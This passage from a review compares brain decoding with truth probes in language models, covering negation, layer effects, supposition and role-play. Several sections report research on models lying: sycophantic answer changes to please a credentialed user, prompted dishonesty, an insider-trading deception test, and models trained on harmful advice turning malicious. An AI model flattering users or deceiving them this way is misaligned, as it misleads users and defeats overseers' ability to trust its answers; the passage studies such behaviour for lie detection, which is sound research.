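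The ventromedial difference seems to be real. The same research group had also found it in an earlier study that measured certainty separately, although the strongest effect there was for uncertainty, in a different part of the prefrontal cortex. Bruns and colleagues explain that activity in the ventromedial region drops during both belief and disbelief, and drops further for disbelief, so it would be misleading to say that believing something switches the region on. The region also responds to other things. In their experiment, the largest cluster of activity appeared when they compared statements about oneself with statements about other people, and it was centred partly on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Healy (2009) reported in the Los Angeles Times that Harris and his collaborators saw no reason to expect any brain region to be dedicated solely to belief and disbelief.

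### Reverse inference

Harris and his co-authors drew a bolder conclusion from the anterior insula. Because this region responds to unpleasant tastes and smells, they suggested that "false propositions might actually disgust us". Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls inferring a mental process from activity in a region reverse inference, and describes an "epidemic" of it. Most imaging experiments establish that a certain region becomes active when people engage in some process. Activity in that region doesn't establish that they are engaged in that process, because other processes may activate it too.

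Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much. Let L be the claim that a task engages language, and let A be the observation that a given region is active. Then

P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not-L) P(not-L)].

Poldrack estimated these quantities for part of Broca's area, a region that researchers traditionally associate with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons.

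| | Region active | Region not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, so P(A | L) is about 0.19. It was active in 199 of the 2,353 others, which makes P(A | not-L) about 0.085. Suppose that before the scan a researcher thinks it equally likely that the task does or does not involve language. The probability that it does, given activity in the region, is then

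(0.19 × 0.5) / (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

The scan has multiplied the odds by 2.3. This multiplier is called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. If the researcher had started with a probability of 0.2, the scan would have raised it only to about 0.36. Poldrack found that smaller regions are more informative. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, while one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7.

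Activity in the anterior insula is poor evidence of disgust. A meta-analysis, *Comprehensive investigation of predictive processing*, looked up the right anterior insula in two large databases and found associations with reward, memory, reasoning and difficult tasks. Someone who knew only about the association with reward could argue just as well that people find false propositions rewarding.

Trained classifiers use finer patterns than this, but they have the same problem. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* describes decoding as a reverse inference, which is valid only if the pattern is specific to the mental state. The same calculation applies to probes. Suppose a probe gives a high reading for 90% of the statements a model believes, and for 60% of those it doesn't believe but represents as widely accepted. A high reading would then favor the first kind of statement over the second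 by a Bayes factor of only 1.5, and a test on uncontroversial facts would not reveal this weakness.

### Decoding without representation

Poldrack's problem concerns which mental process goes with a pattern of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein raise the more basic problem that the brain may not use the pattern at all. They argue against the decoder's dictum, the view that successful decoding is strong evidence about what a pattern represents.

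They first reconstruct the case for it. Many neuroscientists think that groups of neurons carry information jointly, and that other parts of the brain read it by taking something like a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so if it can extract some information, the rest of the brain should be able to as well. Supporters of the dictum accept that this argument fails for nonlinear classifiers, which are powerful enough to extract information that the brain couldn't use.

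Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A classifier will use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not that difference matters to the brain. The striped patterns are an example. Neurons in V1 that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns too fine for fMRI to resolve, so it is puzzling that the decoding works at all. Kamitani and Tong proposed that the columns are slightly uneven, so that each voxel happens to contain a few more cells of one preference than another. Other researchers have suggested that the decoder uses a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. Kamitani and Tong tested one version of the large-scale explanation by removing differences between broad sectors of the map. The average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7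 degrees, which favoured their own account, but the dispute continued. Twelve years later, Ritchie and his co-authors wrote that nobody yet knew what information the classifiers were using, even in one of the best-understood areas of the brain.

Results for moving patterns are harder to reconcile with the dictum. Most cells in area MT respond to the direction of motion, and neuroscientists generally agree that MT specialises in motion. Fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. This shows that higher decoding accuracy is a bad guide to where the brain represents something. The V1 result isn't a clean false positive, though, since V1 does contain some motion-sensitive cells.

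Low decoding accuracy can also mislead. Single-neuron recordings in monkeys show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent face identity, but researchers failed to decode identity from fMRI scans of the same patches.

Even when a brain represents the decoded information, it may not do so in the researchers' terms. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two forms are quite different, but the systematic mapping between them was enough for the decoding to work. Similarly, a classifier that sorts a model's activations into "true" and "false" doesn't by itself show that the model uses those two categories.

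Researchers can strengthen the evidence by connecting the decoded information to behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while researchers decoded the shape category from two visual areas. Decoding from the early visual cortex worked whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area, worked only when the answer was correct. This suggests that people relied on the information in the later area. Ritchie and his co-authors consider such results useful but insufficient, because the decoded information may only correlate with the information that drives behaviour, which could be stored elsewhere in the brain.

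Ritchie and his co-authors prefer tests that use the detailed structure of brain activity patterns. For example, if two patterns lie on the same side of a classifier's boundary, the one closer to it should correspond to a harder decision. In two studies, people took longer to categorise objects whose patterns lay near the boundary. A classifier exploiting an irrelevant difference would be less likely to predict these response times. They see such evidence as progress but don't claim that it settles what the brain represents.

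### Stimulating neurons that respond to motion

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that a pattern of brain activity represents something about the world if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. This definition resembles Harding's use criterion, and testing whether a pattern meets it also requires an intervention.

In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to watch moving dots and report which of two directions they were moving in. They placed an electrode in area MT, among neurons that respond most strongly to motion in one direction. When they passed a small current through the electrode while a monkey watched the dots, the monkey chose that direction more often. For example, stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to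 upward motion made a monkey more likely to report that the dots were moving up.

The researchers could predict the direction of this change because they had already recorded which motion the cells responded to, and the current pushed the monkey's judgement towards that motion. This specific shift is much better evidence than a general loss of accuracy would have been that the rest of the brain treats activity in those cells as a sign of motion in their preferred direction. A loss of accuracy would have shown only that the area matters to the task in some way. The shift also came from stimulating MT, the area where the fMRI classifier had done worse.

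The stimulated neurons seem to contribute evidence to the monkey's decision, and the current does not seem to simply trigger a trained movement. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys respond as soon as they were ready by looking at one of two targets, and measured how long they took. Stimulation changed the response times even on trials where the monkey chose the other direction, which a current that only triggered an eye movement should not have done. The researchers concluded that the brain compares the evidence for the two directions and adds it up until there is enough to decide.

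The MT neurons in these experiments supply sensory evidence for the monkey's judgement about how the dots are moving, which is different from encoding a belief. Researchers also couldn't easily run an equivalent experiment on someone's belief that Paris is in France, because they don't know which neurons to stimulate. The regions that Harris and his co-authors found would help little, because they respond in much the same way whatever the statement is about.

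### How networks differ from brains

Much of what makes brain decoding difficult disappears in a language model. An fMRI scan gives a blurred and delayed trace of neural activity, and part of the dispute over V1 is about how that trace arises, whereas a probe receives the same numbers as the network's next layer. The case for using a linear classifier as a stand-in for the rest of the system is also stronger here, because each layer begins by computing weighted sums of its (rescaled) input. If a linear probe can extract some information from an activation, the next layer could in principle do the same, but its weights may not use the direction the probe found. The central objection from Ritchie and his colleagues therefore applies to probes too, even though their evidence comes from scans.

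Researchers can also intervene on networks far more precisely than on brains. An electrode stimulates whatever cells lie near its tip, whereas steering can change a single activation in a chosen direction. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a model's memory is easy to reset, because each new conversation begins in the same state. An experimenter can therefore run the same sentence with and without an intervention as often as needed, while a person would remember having seen the sentence before.

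The labels are a bigger problem for probes than for most brain decoders. Haynes and his co-authors labelled a scan "adding" based on what the person went on to do, and Harris and his co-authors took their labels from the participants' own verdicts. But the labels for a typical truth probe record whether the statement is true, regardless of what the model would answer. If neuroscientists trained a decoder this way, its success at predicting from a scan whether a statement is correct would not show that it had detected what the person believed.

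Researchers could instead take the labels from the model's own answers, but the probe might then detect only the word the model is about to produce. Haynes and his colleagues faced the same problem with finger movements, and solved it by showing the possible answers in random positions after the delay. A similar method works for a language model. If the experimenter explains only after the statement whether "A" means true and "B" false, or the other way round, the activation at the end of the statement can't reflect which letter the model will have to choose.

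Even then, it isn't clear that the answer expresses a belief. When someone in a scanner presses the button for "true", we take this as a sign of belief because it fits with their other behaviour, such as acting and betting on what they say they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein note that if a person chooses a dollar if P over a dollar if Q, we can conclude that they think P more likely, but a model can't collect the money and might not care about it. In 2024, they also thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to support conclusions about belief, since models did no long-term planning. Models that carry out long tasks as agents now provide much more behaviour to examine, but we still lack the common ground with them that a shared evolutionary and cultural history gives us with other people. The neuroscientists who scanned people also assumed that their participants had beliefs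 and looked for the corresponding brain activity, whereas people who probe language models often hope that the probe will help to show whether the models have beliefs at all.

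## Whether models have one general direction for truth

Stephen Schiffer suggested picturing belief as a box in the head, and Jerry Fodor took up the picture in *Psychosemantics*. To believe that it is raining is to have a representation that means "it is raining" in the belief box, and to want it to rain is to have the same representation in a desire box. Both philosophers meant "in the belief box" as shorthand for a functional role, not a literal place in the head. People reason from the representations that have this role and act as if those representations were true.

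The picture leaves open how a brain or a network would distinguish its beliefs from everything else it represents. It might store them in a separate place, or it might mark them. In a language model, some directions in the activation at the end of "Paris is in France" could carry information about Paris and France, while another direction could carry the mark. Later layers could then treat the statement as true or false based on that mark alone.

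If a truth direction is a stamp of this kind, it should be general, because the belief role is the same whatever a belief is about. The same direction should mark accepted statements about cities, sums and Spanish vocabulary, with or without the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein wanted this uniformity so that outsiders could read a model's representations, but here it is a prediction about the model. The prediction tests only whether the model uses a single stamp, and a model might mark its beliefs in several ways. Evidence against a single general direction would therefore not show that the model has no beliefs.

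### Finding a direction by averaging

The simplest way to look for a truth direction is to average the activations of some true statements, average those of some false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones. Once the activations are centred to have an overall mean of zero, the probe's estimate for an activation h is p = σ(θ · h). The probe classifies a statement as true if the score θ · h is positive and as false if it is negative.

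Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing and give a reason to prefer it to the usual way of fitting w. Suppose the direction for truth partly overlaps with the direction for some other feature. A fitted probe will tilt away from the other feature, because this separates the training statements more cleanly. The tilted probe may classify well, but it no longer points in the model's direction for truth.

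Averaging has its own weakness, which is that θ can pick up a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training statements. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the two places in the statement belong together, as Paris and France do, and −3 if they don't, regardless of whether the statement contains "not". Training a probe on the first two statements in the table gives θ = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). Training on all four gives θ = (2, 0).

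| Statement | Activation | Score with θ = (2, 6) | Score with θ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The first probe misclassifies every negated statement, even though the first number in each activation perfectly indicates whether the statement is true. The second probe classifies every statement correctly because the association between the numbers in each activation cancels out in the averages.

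The outcome depends on how strong the association is. If the second number were 1 or −1, the probe trained on plain statements would be θ = (2, 2), and it would score every negated statement zero. If it were 0.2 or −0.2, the probe would classify all four correctly. So even if a network always encodes truth in the same way, a probe could fail completely, perform at chance or succeed, depending only on how prominent another feature is.

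### Early evidence of transfer

Marks and Tegmark tested for a general truth direction by training probes on one kind of statement and testing them on others. They used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the statements were deliberately simple: that a city is in a certain country, that one number is larger or smaller than another, or that a Spanish word has a certain English meaning. They also made versions of these statements with "not", "and" and "or", and borrowed messier collections of facts from earlier work.

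In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" seems to have little in common with a wrong translation except that both are false. Probes generalised less well in the smallest model. Training on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation, as the worked example suggests.

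True sentences are often likely sentences, so the probes might have detected likely text instead of truth. To check, Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset of 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token according to an earlier LLaMA model. Probes trained to tell these apart did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. But they did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood often differ. For example, the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the sentence false.

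Marks and Tegmark admit that their statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify. The direction they found generalizes across topics, but it may represent one of those other properties rather than truth.

### Negation at different depths

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negated statements, and in 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One, t_G, is the same for all statements. The other, t_P, reverses when the statement contains a negation. Roughly, then, an activation is

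h ≈ average + τ t_G + τ s t_P,

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. In the worked example, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 3). A probe trained on plain statements learns the sum of the two directions, which is the wrong combination for negated ones.

Bürger and his co-authors found this pattern in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on the general direction detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%. This was encouraging for the belief-box view, since the general direction seemed to isolate a marker that earlier probes had mixed up with something else.

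But their analysis focused on a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and found that the results depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means they still separated true from false but with the two classes swapped. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

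Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger had used, they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The two-direction structure therefore looks like a stage the model passes through while it processes the sentence. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one that did so for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned later still.

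This is compatible with a stamp of acceptance. Nobody can accept or reject "Paris is not in Australia" before taking in the "not", so the stamp should appear only after the model has combined the parts of the sentence. A probe on an early layer that scores almost perfectly on statements without negation has probably found associations, such as the one between Paris and France, rather than truth, and its score on those statements doesn't reveal the difference. High accuracy is a poor guide to the layer where a model represents truth, much as decoding accuracy was a poor guide to where the brain represents motion.

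Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions in the two cases were almost at right angles in many layers. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. The cue to reply therefore had a large effect on the direction, and the probe may partly have picked up the reply the model was about to give.

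Other kinds of context seem to matter less in deeper layers. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compares truth directions with and without added context in four models and finds that the directions are roughly at right angles in early layers but converge in the middle ones.

### When the model has to work out the answer

The statements about cities and translations in these experiments mostly require recall. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that the model had to work out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained and tested on such statements were nearly perfect when the list had two cities. They did worse with three, and their AUROC was about 0.82 with five. Similarly, truth was easy to decode for sums with one operation, like 37 + 15 = 52, but became harder to decode with two or three.

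One explanation is that the model didn't know the answer. An eight-billion-parameter model that has to judge whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 without writing down any steps may well have no belief about it, and a belief box can't contain beliefs the model doesn't have. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell from their data how much of the weakening comes from ignorance.

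The model's ignorance can't explain every failure to transfer. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter lists. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model judges a list of two by checking each city separately, without counting. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums reached an average of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated ones. The direction thus transfers more easily from one subject to another than from a short list to a longer one. A direction that marks the result of judging, however the model reached it, should transfer in both cases.

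### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much wider range of material. Their main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and they assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as the claim that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
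- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, in which the model's reply calls a described action wrong or not wrong.

A probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. One trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is strong evidence that the direction is general. But the statements included fiction, which makes it harder to call the direction a mark of belief, since people who know the story don't believe that Frodo existed.

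Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after adding a short biography of a user with impressive qualifications who favoured a particular answer. They counted an answer as a lie when the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. In the control cases, the same user favoured the model's original answer, and the model kept it. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely distinguished the lies from the controls, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

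If the model was lying, and still accepted its original answer while giving another, the new answer should have lacked the stamp and the probe should have scored higher. But the model may have changed its mind, since a claim from someone with a doctorate in the subject is evidence. In that case it would accept its answer in both the "lies" and the controls, and a probe that read belief correctly would score about 0.5. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had initially been confident, or initially been right, which makes persuasion a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out. A probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95, so the activations did differ between changed and unchanged answers.

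For the other kind of lying, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They paired this prompt with true and false statements, and counted the true ones as lies because they went against what the user had asked for. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing as the user expected should score close to 1. The score was again about 0.55, which fits neither description. The request to pretend seems to have largely removed the difference between true and false along the directions these probes had learned.

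The further training that turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant that answers users may have contributed to the sycophancy result. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the sycophancy data in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. Similar probes scored only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions.

A probe trained on all the data at once did about as well on each kind of statement and lie as the best probe trained on a single kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist even where a probe trained on one dataset fails on another.

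Ying and colleagues then looked for more specific directions by removing the general ones. They trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Several mutually perpendicular directions worked across all the datasets. The first had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of deception about insider trading. After also removing directions that only some of the datasets shared, they could still train a probe for each dataset that worked well on that dataset and hardly at all on the others.

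In a second experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. New probes could still detect the remaining kinds perfectly, but each now transferred to only some of the other kinds. The best explanation was that groups of three to six datasets shared directions. This evidence suggests that the model has truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe trained on one dataset finds a mixture of them.

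### What the angle between two probes shows

Some researchers had already concluded that there is no general direction. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ten datasets to detect errors in the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most probes worked to some extent on other datasets, but rarely better than a method based only on how strongly the model favoured the words of its answer. The probes beat that method mainly when they were trained and tested on tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

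Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the directions themselves using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Across seven tasks, including trivia, biology and mathematics, most pairs of probes scored below 0.5. The most similar pair, trained on two sets of general-knowledge questions, scored above 0.7 and also transferred well. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports no pair above 0.31 across three tasks in five models.

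These studies test whether the model's own answer is correct, which is different from whether the model accepts a statement. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer presumably believes it, so a general mark of belief should be present on confident errors as well as on correct answers. The probes had to distinguish the two, and the signs of an error in arithmetic may have little in common with the signs of an error in trivia. The probes could therefore transfer poorly between subjects even if the model had such a mark.

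Angles can also mislead. Activations in a large model vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Suppose that the variance is 100 for the first number in an activation and 0.01 for the second. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, so they seem to be almost exact opposites. But the second number hardly ever changes, and in practice the two probes give nearly the same verdicts. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

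cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)].

For the two probes in the example, this gives 0.98. In their data, the corrected measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity did much worse (R² = 0.56). This is partly to be expected, because the corrected measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, the result shows that nearly perpendicular probes may be detecting the same thing. Azizian's conclusion rests on both the angles and the poor transfer between most of the tasks.

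### The model's direction or the analyst's

When a general direction appears only if a probe is trained on several subjects together, the researcher's choice of data may have created it. Suppose true statements about cities have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true sums have (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). A probe with w = (1, 1) classifies all of them correctly, but the model may well treat the two subjects separately and never use that combination. In a similar result, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks at once worked about as well as the sum of seven probes trained separately.

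Joint training can also find a direction that was already there, as in the example with negation. We may not be able to tell the two cases apart from the geometry of a single layer. When Bürger's two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for plain statements (t_G + t_P) is at right angles to the one for negated statements (t_G − t_P), just like the directions for cities and sums. We could describe such a layer as having one general direction and one that reverses under negation, or as having two unrelated directions for two kinds of sentence, and both descriptions would predict the same activations.

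For negation, the later layers favour the first description, because there the reversing direction fades and the general one remains. For other kinds of statement, a good test is to try the joint probe on a kind absent from its training, where a sum of unrelated directions would have no reason to work. Results from such tests conflict. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets, found much better transfer, and took this as support for a universal direction. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues doesn't help to decide, because its training included every kind of statement in the test. Their steering results are discouraging, since pushing activations along their general direction slightly worsened the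 model's answers, while pushing along most of the specific directions improved them.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, used optimisation to find directions that flip a model's "Yes" or "No" when added to its activations or removed from them. In two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, they found sets of five perpendicular directions. Mixing the five in any positive proportions flipped nearly every answer, and the set of all such mixtures is called a "cone". But the search was designed to find directions that flipped answers, so it could have found directions that affect the choice between the two words and have nothing to do with truth.

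*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, averaged over 16 models, the direction that identifies true statements is not the exact opposite of the one that identifies false statements. This is compatible with a belief box, which doesn't require belief, disbelief and having no opinion to fall along a single scale from true to false. Someone who rejects a claim has its negation in the belief box, while someone with no opinion has neither the claim nor its negation there.

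If a model has a belief box, its truth direction should follow the model's own view even when the conversation pulls the other way. So far the evidence for this is weak. Truth directions generalise easily across subjects, but they also cover fiction, and they fail when a user disagrees or asks the model to pretend. A less demanding hypothesis, that the model only registers whether it is processing an accurate or inaccurate kind of text, would fit this pattern at least as well. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small model that learned to separate true from false statements because true statements tended to occur together in its training data, as did false ones. Registering the kind of text is enough to predict such data. It could also produce a direction that works for many subjects and shifts when the prompt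 introduces a dishonest speaker, without the model believing any of the statements.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in their 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in their 70-billion-parameter model. Bigger models may therefore have more general directions. But the near-failures on lying also occurred in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the extra training that turns a model into an assistant seems to have worsened the sycophancy result.

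## Belief, supposition, fiction and pretence

People can think about a proposition, reason from it and even act on it without believing it. Two friends planning a day out might say "suppose the museum is shut" to work out what they would do instead. If they make up a story about a shut museum, they imagine that the museum is shut. If they know that Ann thinks the museum is shut, they attribute that belief to her, whether or not they share it.

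In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman described another such attitude, acceptance. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do. A family may budget as if their new roof will cost the highest figure the builder quoted, even though they expect it to cost less.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts supposition as an important attitude alongside belief and desire, and points out that a proposition represented in a network could be a belief, a desire, a credence or a supposition. If a truth probe works on bare statements such as "Paris is in France", that doesn't show which of these it has found.

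### A second box

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in 2000 that a belief box and a desire box are not enough to explain pretence. They discussed an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie in which an adult and a small child pretend to pour tea into two cups. The adult turns one cup upside down, shakes it, and asks which cup is empty. Children point to the cup the adult turned over, although both cups were empty all along.

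The children evidently reason about the pretend tea much as they would about real tea, since they work out that tipping a cup empties it. But they don't believe that the other cup is full. Nichols and Stich concluded that the mind has a separate "possible world box" for representations of imagined or supposed situations. These representations can have the same form and content as beliefs, and the same inference processes work on them. But they play a different role, since people don't normally act on them as if they were true.

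This is a problem for anyone who identifies beliefs by probing. A representation in the possible world box has content, coheres with the other representations there, and affects what a person says next. A probe could detect it, and the next step in the person's reasoning could depend on it, even though it is not a belief.

Researchers can tell the boxes apart by varying how they introduce a proposition. The table shows how three possible markers should respond to a claim about which the model had no firm view.

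| What the model reads | Marker of belief | Marker of "true according to this text" | Marker of "this text mentions it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum has announced that it is shut | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Suppose that the museum is shut | Stays put | Rises | Rises |
| A story in which the museum is shut | Stays put | Rises | Rises |
| Ann thinks that the museum is shut | Stays put, unless Ann is likely to know | Stays put | Rises |

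### How premises move a probe

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how earlier sentences affect a probe's output. They gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis, and labelled each as correct or incorrect in the text. One dataset described pictures the model could not see. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The other dataset used school science questions, such as which month has the shortest days in New York.

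In Llama 2-7b, a linear probe trained on science hypotheses without premises gave them an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. Since the training data contained no premises, the direction the probe found must be sensitive to context. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance but was unaffected by the premises, so if the model also represents whether a hypothesis is true independently of the text, these probes did not detect it.

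They also measured several kinds of inconsistency. Sometimes a premise moved the hypothesis in the wrong direction. More worryingly, premises that should have made no difference often did. For the same probe, random characters in place of the premises changed the reading 1.04 times as much, on average, as the real premises had, and unrelated sentences changed it 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained on examples with premises, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large for text that should have no effect.

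Two further measures concerned premises that the text called incorrect. Suppose the text says it is incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere. If the model follows the text, the premise should no longer support the conclusion about December. If it relies instead on what it learned in training, it should draw the conclusion anyway. In Llama 2-7b, the average for supported hypotheses was 0.59 when the text called the premises incorrect, about a third of the way from 0.50 to 0.78. The model thus seems to have mostly followed the text, while relying partly on what it had learned. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, training to follow instructions strengthened the tendency to follow the text.

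Finally, Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations of affirmed premises in Llama 2-13b towards falsity along the probe's direction, then used the same direction to read the hypothesis. Hypotheses became less probable if the premise supported them and more probable if it contradicted them, by about ten percentage points at most. A premise's position along this direction therefore affects the hypothesis's position.

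Beliefs should behave this way in inference, but suppositions do too. The children at the tea party drew conclusions from premises they didn't believe, and weakening a premise in the possible world box would have weakened the conclusion.

### Playing a part and telling a story

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, came closer to the test in the table. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Their probe read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" after a question and separated factual answers from non-factual ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, the probe's readings reversed too. Because the probe might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, they trained a new one on ordinary and opposite-day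 prompts together, so that its direction had to work for both.

They then used the new probe after scripted conversations in which the model played a part. In one, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions hardly changed, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so that the false answers now looked factual. The model itself answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none afterwards. In another script, two AI characters argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

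Stories changed the readings much less than the role-play did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a language model gaining consciousness had somewhat more.

So the probe roughly passed the test for fiction and failed it for role-play. An actor who plays a god doesn't start to believe they are one, or change their mind every time another character speaks. The probe may have been tracking which answer counts as right at that point in the conversation. After the story, the user is asking about the real world again, whereas in the role-play the model is still answering as the character. Lampinen and colleagues also think role-play explains their results better than a change in what the model believes, though they tested only a few conversations.

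In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that other kinds of role-play have little effect on a probe's scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested it on false claims that the character would have accepted, for example that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model on 300 answers written in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. A prompt describing the character also changed the model's representation of truth very little. The trained model answered in character, but when challenged with "Are you sure?" it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time.

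More thorough training had a larger effect. Training the model on responses based on a written account of the character's worldview, and then on its own self-descriptions in character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Training on harmful medical advice, which can make a model malicious in general, raised the score of claims such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements in a wider test.

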